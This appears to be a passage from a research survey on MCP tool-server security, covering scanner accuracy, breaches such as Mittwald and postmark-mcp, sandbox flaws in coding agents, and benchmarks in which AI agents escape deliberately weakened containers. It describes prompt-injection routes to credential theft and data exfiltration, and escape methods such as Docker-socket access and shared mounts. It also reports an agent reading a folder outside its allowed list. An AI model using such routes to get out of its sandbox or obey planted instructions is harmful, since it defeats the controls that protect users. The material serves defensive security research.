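
The census also includes many programs not meant to run on a network. Only 35.9% of the registry's version records gave a remote address. Programs without a network channel have no login to omit, so including them lowers the rate of missing logins.

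Even among servers in the census that declared the current network channel, 12.3% had a high-severity finding of any kind before correction, far below Zhou's 40.55%. One likely reason is that a text search can find a line that disables authentication but can't easily detect that authentication was never written. Some hosting platforms also give every program a public address, whatever the code specifies.

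In 2026, the security researcher skoveit described two products whose local servers required no login and accepted requests from any website, contrary to the MCP specification's guidance. An internet scan would miss such a server if it listened only on the developer's machine, but a malicious page in the developer's browser could still use its tools.

Applying one study's rate to another's total therefore gives meaningless results. Of the 21,000 services Censys had found by May, 6.83% would be about 1,400, but Censys had already listed tools on more than 11,000 services without logging in. Of the registry's 21,643 servers, 40.55% would be nearly 8,800, but many of those may never run on a network.

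None of these studies reports whether a warning in a server's code predicts that the server will answer without a login. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by testing this on registered servers that have both public code and a live address.

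## Tests of the scanners themselves

The audits disagree about how many tool servers are risky, partly because their scanners make different mistakes. A scanner can flag a safe server (a false alarm) or fail to flag a dangerous one (a miss). To measure how often each happens, a tester needs servers already known to be dangerous and others known to be safe, and few tests have had both.

### Static and dynamic analysis

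Static analysis, which most of the source code audits used, examines code without running it. It is safe, takes few resources, and can cover functions that users rarely call. It fails when the scanner can't parse the programming language or when the code's behavior is obscured. Some MCP scanners assess a server only by the names and descriptions of its tools, without reading the code.

Dynamic analysis starts the server, sends it requests and observes what happens. ZAP (2026), an open-source security scanner, opens an MCP session, lists everything the server offers and sends a realistic request for each one. It then checks the replies for problems and can repeat the requests with hostile inputs. Other dynamic scanners also record what the server's process does on the machine, such as which files it opens.

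An observed effect is strong evidence, but a dynamic scanner can observe only the behaviour it triggers. It may miss a function that needs a login the tester doesn't have, or one that stays inactive until a certain date. Dynamic scanning also requires running the server, which is dangerous without a sandbox if the server is hostile.

### The MCPZoo study

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of scanners. The researchers collected 64,611 different servers and used a group of AI agents to get them running. The agents worked out what software each server needed, built the server and repaired errors until it answered real protocol messages. This produced more than 37,288 servers suitable for dynamic analysis, about 58% of the collection. The first release of the collection, described in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025), had 16,356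 running servers.

Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

At least half of the servers could have a real problem even if fewer than half of the alerts are right, because one server can have several alerts. If a server had three independent alerts, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be seven in eight. But a warning that applies to nearly every server can't help a user choose between them.

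By contrast, Schipper (2026) reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that his own scanner, MCP Observatory, put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He doesn't treat that as proof of safety, because a scanner may also find nothing when it never read the code. In every dashboard he had seen, unread servers looked the same as servers that had been scanned without any findings. MCP Observatory labels the unread ones "insufficient evidence", which in September 2026 applied to 1,944 of its 74,101 servers. Another 20,417 had grades based on out-of-date information.

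### Tests without harmless servers

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of what scanners miss. They wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts and used it to generate 120 servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. These included dangerous launch settings, hostile code that runs at startup and misleading tool descriptions.

The scanner mcp-scan, which focuses on tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools, detected four of the 120. All four had poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner also has to launch a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes.

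AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to read the code and configuration. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code and eight of the ten with dangerous launch settings, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. The results were unstable. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

These figures describe the scanners of 2025, when Zhao and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard on GPT-4o. The generator made the 120 servers from a set of only 37 malicious parts, including five launch commands and seven pieces of startup code, so a scanner that recognised one part could catch several servers.

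In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared static with dynamic analysis in a smaller test. They built a scanner that can do both, mcp-sec-audit, and ran it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers from a public training collection. Static analysis flagged two of the servers, and dynamic analysis flagged all nine.

The static part of mcp-sec-audit missed seven servers because they were written in JavaScript, and it can parse only Python code and tool descriptions. It flagged both Python servers. The test therefore shows that dynamic analysis can work across languages, but not that it finds more flaws than static analysis in code that a static scanner can parse.

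The 9 out of 9 result does not measure false alarms, because the test included no harmless servers. A program that labelled every server risky would have scored the same. The risk scores give some reason to suspect a milder version of this problem. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same dynamic risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although one had outdated packages, another imitated a trusted name and others carried planted instructions. The scanner may have reacted to something they shared, such as the normal activity of a JavaScript program starting up. Running a few harmless JavaScript servers would show whether it did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can produce false alarms and misses.

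*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a rule engine that watches the system calls of a running agent. The engine flagged 100% of both the attacked and the harmless sessions, because its default rules were meant for ordinary servers and reacted to the normal behaviour of Claude's command-line program.

### Tests with harmless servers

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, using 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had each checked and found free of such flaws. All the flaws were of one type, in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file.

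Neither MCPSafetyScanner nor Cisco's MCP scanner could distinguish the vulnerable servers from the harmless ones. MCPSafetyScanner, a dynamic scanner run by AI agents, flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the harmless ones, while Cisco's scanner flagged 35 and 32. MCPSafetyScanner often flagged normal abilities, such as file access, as evidence of a compromise, and its probes often failed to reach the vulnerable code. Cisco's scanner relied mainly on tool descriptions, so it flagged powerful but legitimate tools and couldn't detect flaws in the code.

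Cisco's scanner is also meant to catch poisoned descriptions, which this test left out. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* covers that case, using sessions in which an attacker had tampered with a tool server. With only its pattern rules switched on, the scanner flagged 15.9% of the attacked sessions and 16.3% of the harmless ones. It missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and attacks that changed the code but not the tool list.

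The scanner that *VIPER-MCP* introduces did much better, with no false alarms and only ten misses among the 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%). It traces suspicious inputs through the code, then has an agent call the tool and reports a flaw only if it observes the effect. However, 67 of the 130 servers were in the test because this scanner had found their flaws earlier. If all ten misses were among the other 63, its miss rate on flaws that other people found would be 16%.

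The results also depended on which language model wrote the scanner's test requests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scanner triggered almost no flaws because the model refused to help. A user who saw only an empty report might have concluded that the servers were safe.

### What a warning is worth

Even a scanner that catches most dangerous servers can produce mostly wrong warnings if dangerous servers are rare. Suppose that 8% of servers are truly dangerous, and that a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 50% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 servers:

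- 80 are dangerous, and the scanner flags 72 of them.
- 920 are safe, and the scanner flags 460 of them.
- 72 of the 532 warnings are correct, or 13.5%.

The 8% is an assumption. It is close to the 7.6% of servers that Kraishan estimated to have a high-severity weakness, but a weakness doesn't always make a server dangerous.

A warning from this scanner raises the chance that a server is dangerous from 8% to 13.5%. The absence of a warning is more informative, lowering the chance to 1.7% (8 of 468 unflagged servers). Catching every dangerous server would raise the share of warnings that are correct only to 14.8%, but cutting false alarms from 50% to 5% of safe servers would raise it to 61%.

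The assumed error rates are realistic for at least one product. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner for agent skills, which flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones. 69% of the warnings were correct, but only because more than half of the tested skills were malicious. The next table applies the measured rates to a population in which 8% are dangerous.

| Scanner | Test | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Correct warnings if 8% are dangerous |
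|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed scanner | Example above | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Cisco, for skills | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% | 12.6% |
| Cisco, for MCP | *VIPER-MCP* | 27% | 25% | 8.7% |
| Cisco, for MCP, pattern rules only | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | 15.9% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | *VIPER-MCP* | 36% | 43% | 6.8% |

In the last three rows, a flagged server is about as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. The absence of a warning is also weak evidence of safety. With Cisco's rates from *VIPER-MCP*, it would lower the chance that a server is dangerous only from 8% to 7.8%.

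### Warnings on real servers

Researchers have also checked scanner warnings on ordinary public servers, where nobody knows the full list of flaws. Zha and colleagues ran other scanners on the 100 servers they used to test SCAN-MCP and tried to reproduce every reported flaw.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Language model given the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
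| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Cisco, for MCP | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that an attacker couldn't reach or control. AI-Infra-Guard reported harmless behaviour, such as ordinary error messages, as leaks. Cisco's scanner ran in a mode that compares each tool's code with its description, so it didn't check for most of these flaws.

SCAN-MCP had high precision but missed real flaws. Together, SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard found 148 confirmed flaws in single tools, of which SCAN-MCP found 105 (71%) and missed 43. With its filters switched off, SCAN-MCP made 519 reports, of which Zha and colleagues confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports, but also 44 real flaws. Such filtering may suit a registry with thousands of servers to review, but not a company about to connect a single server to its payroll system.

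Having one language model check another's findings doesn't remove all the errors. In the Trend Micro scan by Oliveira and Fiser, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. A different model then reviewed a random 2,287 of these and kept 438. People confirmed 93 of the 438, or 21%. The published rate of about 4% (93 of 2,287) could be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 that the model rejected.

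Small reviews show the same kinds of mistake. *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt) examined 33 local servers and judged only 6 of 27 pattern matches to be genuine concerns. Eight of the matches were flagged as planted instructions but only told the model to call one tool before another. VirusTotal (2025) acknowledges that its AI scanner rated many tiny demonstration projects "likely malicious" because they lacked basic security features.

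### When scanners disagree

Running several scanners often gives conflicting results, though the largest comparisons cover skills rather than tool servers. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings, or 38%. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least two scanners flagged 2,370 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. Acting only on unanimous warnings would reduce false alarms, but would probably let many malicious skills through.

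Scanners that disagree about a server can both be right if they look for different things, although Schipper argues that at most one can be. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared scanner warnings on a skill registry with the registry's final verdicts. VirusTotal, which searches for malware in bundled code, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry judged merely suspicious. A user who knows what each scanner covers can combine their results, but a single "safe" or "risky" badge hides the difference.

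### What a scanner can decide

Scanners are most reliable at finding problems that are visible in the text, such as a loose version range in a dependency list. In Kraishan's census, 93% of the sampled warnings about unpinned dependencies were correct, compared with 24% of those about over-broad permissions.

Determining whether outside input can reach a command is harder. A dynamic test can sometimes prove that it does, but a failed test doesn't rule this out, because the scanner may have used the wrong input or lacked a login.

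No scanner can determine from the code alone whether a file permission exceeds the tool's purpose. Huang and colleagues give the example of a server built to read local financial reports. Their scanner rates the server's file access as a high risk, although the server needs it to work. Cankurt found nine warnings on a browser server for taking screenshots, opening pages and running scripts, all of which the server was designed to do.

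Comparing the code with the tool's description helps only if the description is accurate and specific. The developer writes it, and a vague description such as "manages your files" would justify almost any access. The right limit also depends on what the user is doing. The same file-reading code may need access to a whole home folder to make a backup but only one folder to summarise meeting notes. When mcp-sec-audit detects that code reads files, it recommends mounting only the necessary folders, read-only if possible, but the user still has to decide which folders are necessary.

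## Published flaws and breaches

Audits show that many tool servers could do serious damage, but not whether anyone has made one do so. Published incidents provide some evidence of that. In some, an attacker or researcher broke a barrier, such as a folder limit, while in others they only used access that the server or agent already had. A stronger sandbox may stop an attacker who has to break out of it, but it doesn't remove access that someone granted on purpose.

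### Confirmed breaches

Mittwald, a German web host popular with agencies, ran a tool server that connected customers' AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel for websites and hosting. The server handled session tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. David (2026) explains in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that each token gave the same rights in mStudio as the customer had, including access to all the same projects. A thief with such a token needs neither the password nor the second login factor.

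The German web host Mittwald had not disclosed the flaw by mid-November 2026. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that it may have been in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, then spent several days acting like an ordinary customer. On October 27 they registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on November 4 and switched the server off.

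In those eight days the attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the tool server and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald says the attacker obtained no passwords and that it has found no customer data published online. It is telling affected customers individually whether anyone retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes. This account rests on Mittwald's own statements. The company also believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps in its logs were only seconds apart, but ordinary scripts are just as fast.

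Mittwald revoked all tokens, blocked API keys and closed mStudio and SSH access for about two days. It advised anyone who had used the tool server since October 27 to assume they had been compromised and replace every credential stored in their projects. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports a second attack on the night before November 12, this time through the company's website. Mittwald found no sign that this attack had reached internal systems. The tool server was still offline on November 13.

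Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, since a thief with a token for one project could not have opened the customer's others. KIberblick recommends checking whether a provider can restrict a token to single projects or to read-only access. The flaw could still have exposed many customers' tokens, though, and even a read-only token may reveal passwords stored in a project. A container around the tool server would probably have made little difference, since the server had to handle the tokens to work.

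EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* describes a breach at Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure for other companies. A tool server in the company's development environment required no login and held excessive "cluster-admin" rights, which normally give full control over a group of machines that run containers. The attacker later used compromised machine identities, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves, to enter parts of the production systems, and used a VPN key to reach the database network. The attacker queried a production database, which may have exposed some customers' names and email addresses.

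Requiring a login would have kept strangers off that server. Narrower rights would have limited what an intruder could do, and development-only credentials would have made it harder to reach production. Running the server in a test environment gave little protection because keys in that environment also worked elsewhere.

In the third breach, the server itself contained a backdoor. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that one release of postmark-mcp, which users let handle their email, stole their messages. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, put the number of compromised installations at 1,500 a week. The developer deleted the package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, but that did not remove it from machines already running it. Koi advised users to uninstall it, replace any credentials it might have seen and check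 each update of every server they use.

Fewer host privileges would not have protected the messages, because a server that sends email has to handle their text whether it runs in a hardened container or directly on a laptop. Denying the server access to the user's other files and keys would only have kept the theft from spreading beyond the messages.

### Smithery's hosting service

In the remaining cases, researchers rather than attackers found the flaws, and they reported them to the vendors. Smithery, a registry that also hosts tool servers, builds an image from each submitted project and runs it on the cloud platform Fly.io. The build machine held a Fly.io token for storing the finished images.

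GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes two faults that compounded each other. A submitted project could point the build process at a folder outside its own code, so a malicious project could read files in the build account's home folder, including one that contained the Fly.io token. The token also had far more power than it needed. Fly.io uses the same type of credential for storing images and for controlling machines, distinguished only by the privileges attached to each token, and this token had privileges for both.

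With the token, GitGuardian's researchers could list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers, and run commands on them. They recorded one server's incoming traffic and found a caller's API key in it. An attacker could have collected keys from thousands of customers the same way, though GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had. GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13, 2025. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on June 15.

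Because the token had more privileges than it needed, a leak from one folder led to control of the whole service. A token that could only store images would have kept the researchers off the running servers, although an attacker might still have tampered with images that Smithery would run later. Customers had fewer ways to protect themselves. A customer who chose a well-written server with few permissions would still have sent it an API key, and an attacker in control of the platform could have read that key when it arrived. A key with narrow rights that expired soon would have been less useful to the attacker.

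### The filesystem server's folder limit

Anthropic's filesystem server lets an agent read, create and change files. The user lists the folders the agent may work in, and the server's own code is supposed to refuse requests for anything else.

Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two flaws in that code. One check tested only whether a requested path began with the path of an allowed folder, so it also accepted neighbouring folders whose names began the same way. The other flaw concerned symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The server detected that a link led outside the allowed folder, but its error handling then applied a weaker check that let the request through.

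Together, the flaws let Beber read and write anywhere on the disk that the server's account could. Write access was enough to make a program run the next time the user logged in. In Beber's tests, Claude noted that it had accessed a folder that wasn't on its list and that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after it had carried out the request.

Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on July 1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) covers the faulty path comparison, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers the flaw involving links. The two entries list slightly different older releases as the first safe ones, but version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws.

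A container would have helped more in this case than in any of the others. If its only mount had been the allowed folder, the faulty checks would still have approved the requests, but the server could not have opened the user's other files. Beber recommends least privilege, without which a mistake in a few lines of code exposes the whole account. Least privilege would also have kept a server from running as an administrator for convenience.

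### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

A container with one writable mount does not control what happens to the files in that mount. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding tools: the editors Cursor and Antigravity, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents in these tools can usually read and change the user's project folder, while a sandbox protects the rest of the machine. These agents run commands themselves rather than through a separate tool server, but a tool server with a writable project folder would have the same problem.

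Many files in a project folder can determine which programs an editor starts, how it tests the code and what it does when somebody opens the project. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that agents could write such files inside the sandbox and that programs outside it would then act on them. An attack would start with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a project's documentation.

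| Product | What the agent could do | What happened outside the sandbox | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Change the project's Python environment | An extension ran a program from it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Write Git settings that the sandbox's path rules missed | An extension acted on the settings | Patched |
| Cursor | Write commands into a project settings file | Cursor ran the commands | Patched |
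| Antigravity | Write a task file for the editor | The host ran the task | Downgraded by Google |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Connect to Docker's control socket | Docker did work that the agent was not allowed to do | Fixed |
| Codex | Run a Git command from a list of safe commands | The command had unsafe side effects | Patched |
| Antigravity | Use system features missing from the sandbox's blocklist | Code ran without the sandbox's limits | Downgraded by Google |

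Only the last row plainly shows a failure of the sandbox's own rules, because its profile allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid. The Git settings in the second row also bypassed a rule. In the other five findings, the agent mostly stayed within its permissions, and the damage came from a program that trusted the result or from a command whose name looked harmless.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the flaws. Developers often open strangers' repositories, so needing the user's trust limits attackers less than it might seem.

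The sandboxes still blocked direct access to the rest of the machine, and an attacker had to find a program outside the sandbox that would act on the agent's files. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". Pillar also sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff. But its list of seven weak points is specific, and vendors fixed five of them.

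Removing write access would have prevented the four findings that involve project files, but a coding agent that can't write files is of little use. Cohen and colleagues recommend narrower changes, such as asking the user before an agent changes files that can start programs, running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and blocking the Docker socket unless the task needs it.

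Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three related flaws in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each, Claude Code processed material from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, a hostile project could run commands as soon as the user started Claude Code in its folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying this processing until the user agrees.

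### Claude Cowork's shared disk

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, was meant to have a stronger boundary. When it works locally, it runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Anthropic says the design lets the virtual machine access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, and keeps the user's credentials outside it.

Researchers at Accomplish AI found a way around this on Macs. The virtual machine also had a writable connection to the host's entire file system, which only the root account inside the virtual machine was supposed to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary session become root. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent could then reach anything the Mac's user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

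The researchers connected one folder, sent Claude a short message and watched it read and write files far outside that folder, with no permission prompt. They estimated that the problem exposed roughly 500,000 macOS users who ran Cowork locally. This was a demonstration, and the estimate is not a count of people whose files were taken.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix, according to The Hacker News, which The Next Web cites. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the user's disk. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls this a partial mitigation. People who run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden the settings themselves, for instance by restricting which files the virtual machine shares.

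Here too, a narrower mount would have prevented most of the damage. If the virtual machine had shared only the selected folder, gaining root inside it would have given an agent little more access to the Mac. The researchers didn't have to break the hypervisor, because they could reach the Mac through the shared disk.

A malicious tool server would not need this escape, because Cowork's virtual machine contains the code the agent writes but not the local tool servers it calls. Anthropic had sensible practical reasons for moving these servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated and sometimes needed other programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user decides to install.

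### Broken barriers and allowed access

| Case | Barrier broken | Access that was already there |
|---|---|---|
| Mittwald | An undisclosed flaw in the tool server | Session tokens with customers' full rights |
| Chainstack | No login to break at the tool server | Administrator rights over a development cluster |
| postmark-mcp | None | Users' email |
| Smithery | A folder limit in the build process | A token that controlled the hosted servers |
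| Filesystem server | A folder check in the server's code | The rest of the user's files |
| Pillar's findings | Sandbox rules in two of seven | Writable project files, the Docker socket, approved commands |
| Claude Cowork | The limit on root rights inside the virtual machine | A writable connection to the whole disk |

Breaking a barrier was rarely enough to do much harm. At Smithery, it exposed a folder of files, and the token made the rest of the harm possible. In Cowork, it gave root rights inside a virtual machine, which would have been far less useful to an attacker without the shared disk. The Docker gateway flaw follows the same pattern, since the gateway itself provided the dangerous mounts.

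The weak points in the demonstrations were mostly newer code and settings around the standard isolation software, and none of the demonstrations needed a flaw in a hypervisor or the host machine's kernel. Anthropic found the same in its own products, where hypervisors and system call filters proved dependable but a network proxy it had written itself did not.

That proxy let Cowork connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's service, which Cowork depends on. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company now checks each request's account as well as its destination.

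Permission to use an address is therefore permission to use everything the service behind it offers. For example, a tool server allowed to contact GitHub may be able to publish files there as well as read them. A filter that only checks addresses can't allow reading while blocking publishing, though a read-only token could.

A user can also unknowingly pass a harmful instruction to the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to steal the employee's cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network connections available to the agent would have stopped the theft, because the model had no reason to treat an instruction from its own user as suspect.

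A barrier can also be missing without anyone noticing. If a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, an agent could reach real systems without breaking out.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

These cases can't show how often tool servers cause harm or which kind of failure is most common. Researchers tend to study well-known products, and they publish the attacks that worked. Several work for companies that sell protection against the problems they describe. People seldom report attacks that a sandbox stopped, so sandboxes probably look worse in the published record than they are in use.

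Misuse of allowed access is probably underreported for a different reason, which is that it leaves few traces. Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Mittwald's attacker disguised the preparations as normal customer behaviour, and the company took eight days to notice the intrusion itself. If a more careful attacker used a valid token to steal data, the theft might never be noticed or reported.

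Companies also vary in how much detail they publish. GitGuardian and Beber explained their findings in full after the vendors fixed the flaws, but Mittwald's customers still did not know in mid-November what the flaw was. It is therefore impossible to say whether a better sandbox around Mittwald's server would have protected the tokens. Measuring how well sandboxes work requires tests that record failed escapes as well as successful ones.

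## Experiments on whether containers and virtual machines hold

Published incident reports rarely include failed escape attempts, but experiments can count them. In a typical test, researchers give an agent a command line inside a sandbox and tell it to read a file that exists only outside the sandbox. The file contains a secret string, called a flag, so an agent that reports the right string must have gained access to the file.

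The results apply most directly to an attacker whose code already runs inside a tool server's container, and to a subverted agent with a tool that runs commands.

### Containers weakened on purpose

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 and later added results for newer models. It has 18 containers, each with a known weakness that the team deliberately added. Eight of the weaknesses involve the container software or its settings, six involve the Linux kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. An expert rated each container's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to escape, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings.

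Each container ran inside a virtual machine that stood in for the host machine and held the flag. An agent that escaped the container was therefore still inside the virtual machine. The agents knew they had to escape, but not which weakness the container had. They usually had root privileges in the container and a network connection, and nobody was watching for intruders. Each model had five attempts at each container, of up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) each.

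The best models of late 2025 usually escaped from containers at levels 1 and 2, the easiest, which an expert could solve in under half an hour. These containers had dangerous settings such as privileged mode, writable host mounts or access to the Docker daemon. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts (95% interval 26% to 56%). Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5. Smaller models could often exploit a bad setting but did much worse when they had to adapt an attack to the kernel or container software. Across all levels, Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku in 18%.

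Every container in the benchmark had a weakness, and the team had checked that a prepared solution could exploit it. The 40% is therefore the chance that a model finds and exploits a weakness that exists. The chance of escape from an ordinary container also depends on how common such weaknesses are, which no audit has measured for tool servers. If one container in ten had a level 3 weakness and there were no other weaknesses, a model with a 40% success rate would escape from about 4% of all containers.

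The experiment does suggest that weaknesses are easy to leave behind by accident. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended routes to the flag, two of which relied on default logins for the virtual machine. The team disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed kernel features that the tests didn't need. A developer who copies a launch command from a setup guide is unlikely to be more careful than specialists who were building containers to test whether they hold.

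An attacker may also know more than the agents in the main test did. When told which weakness a container had, both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped much sooner at small token budgets. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. A tool server's recommended launch settings are often public, so an attacker who plants instructions for an agent could include a similar hint.

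Many attempts cost only about $1. The average success rate across many containers rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the token budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure on a small budget doesn't show that a model can't exploit a particular weakness.

### The same containers a few months later

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, escaped from all 18 containers at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so comparing it with the late-2025 models doesn't separate the improvement in the model from the effect of the higher token limit. That distinction matters less for deciding whether a container is safe, since an attacker can use a stronger model with a higher token limit.

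Some attempts failed. The newer models often crashed the sandbox while trying to escape, and then could not run further commands.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failed attempts in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) |

If Mythos Preview made five attempts at each of 18 containers, it failed in 14 of 90 attempts, or about 16%. All 14 failures ended in a crash, so they give little evidence about which weaknesses it was unable to exploit. The median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript.

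Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real deployment and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for a monitored server, but on a laptop the user might lose unsaved work, blame the operating system and start the agent again. Some crashes took down the whole virtual machine, which represents the user's computer, while others affected only the container.

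The late-2025 models scored zero at the hardest levels, but within a few months that result no longer reflected what AI could do. The benchmark doesn't include a container with no known weakness, so it can't show how Mythos Preview would fare against one.

### Hardened containers

*AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* is a sponsored article by Arnaud Fanthomme, a researcher at the security company Escape, published in Help Net Security on December 8, 2026. Fanthomme's team set up eleven containers, nine with a bad setting and two that they believed were secure. One of the two was a hardened container run by runc, the standard program for starting Linux containers. The other had the same settings but ran under gVisor, Google's user-space kernel.

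Four Claude models made 63 attempts in total, with a budget of $2 each. The prompt truthfully described the exercise as authorised and gave the location of the flag outside the container. The flag changed with every attempt, and the only tool ran commands inside the container, so the agent couldn't look up the answer in the project's files.

Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from the five easiest, needing one attempt, less than 30 cents and under four minutes for each. No model escaped from either hardened container.

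The strength of the last result depends on the number of attempts. Opus 5 attempted the first eight containers and the two hardened ones three times each. If the other three models each attempted these ten once, that makes 60 attempts, and the remaining three attempts would be on the ninth container, which the team tested separately. There would then have been six attempts on each hardened container, or 12 in total.

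The chance of escape can be above zero even if all 12 attempts fail. If each attempt has a chance p of escape, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts counted | n | 95% upper bound on the chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Both hardened containers, all four models | 12 | 22% |
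| One hardened container, all four models | 6 | 39% |
| One hardened container, Opus 5 only | 3 | 63% |
| One hardened container, Opus 5.5 only | 1 | 95% |

The 22% is the largest escape rate that fits the data reasonably well, not an estimate of the rate. It also assumes that all 12 attempts were equally likely to succeed, although Haiku was clearly weaker than the other models. Opus 5.5, the model that got furthest, seems to have made only one attempt at each hardened container, which is too few to rule out even a high chance of escape.

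Even a fairly low escape rate would matter because an attacker can try again. If the true chance of escape were 5%, twelve attempts in a row would still fail about 54% of the time. But an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success and would spend no more than $100 on Escape's budget. Bringing the upper bound below 5% takes 59 attempts without an escape, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. A larger test would be affordable, since 299 attempts at $2 each would cost less than $600.

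Attempts to escape the same container may not be independent, though. If a model can't find any weakness in the container, trying 50 times won't help.

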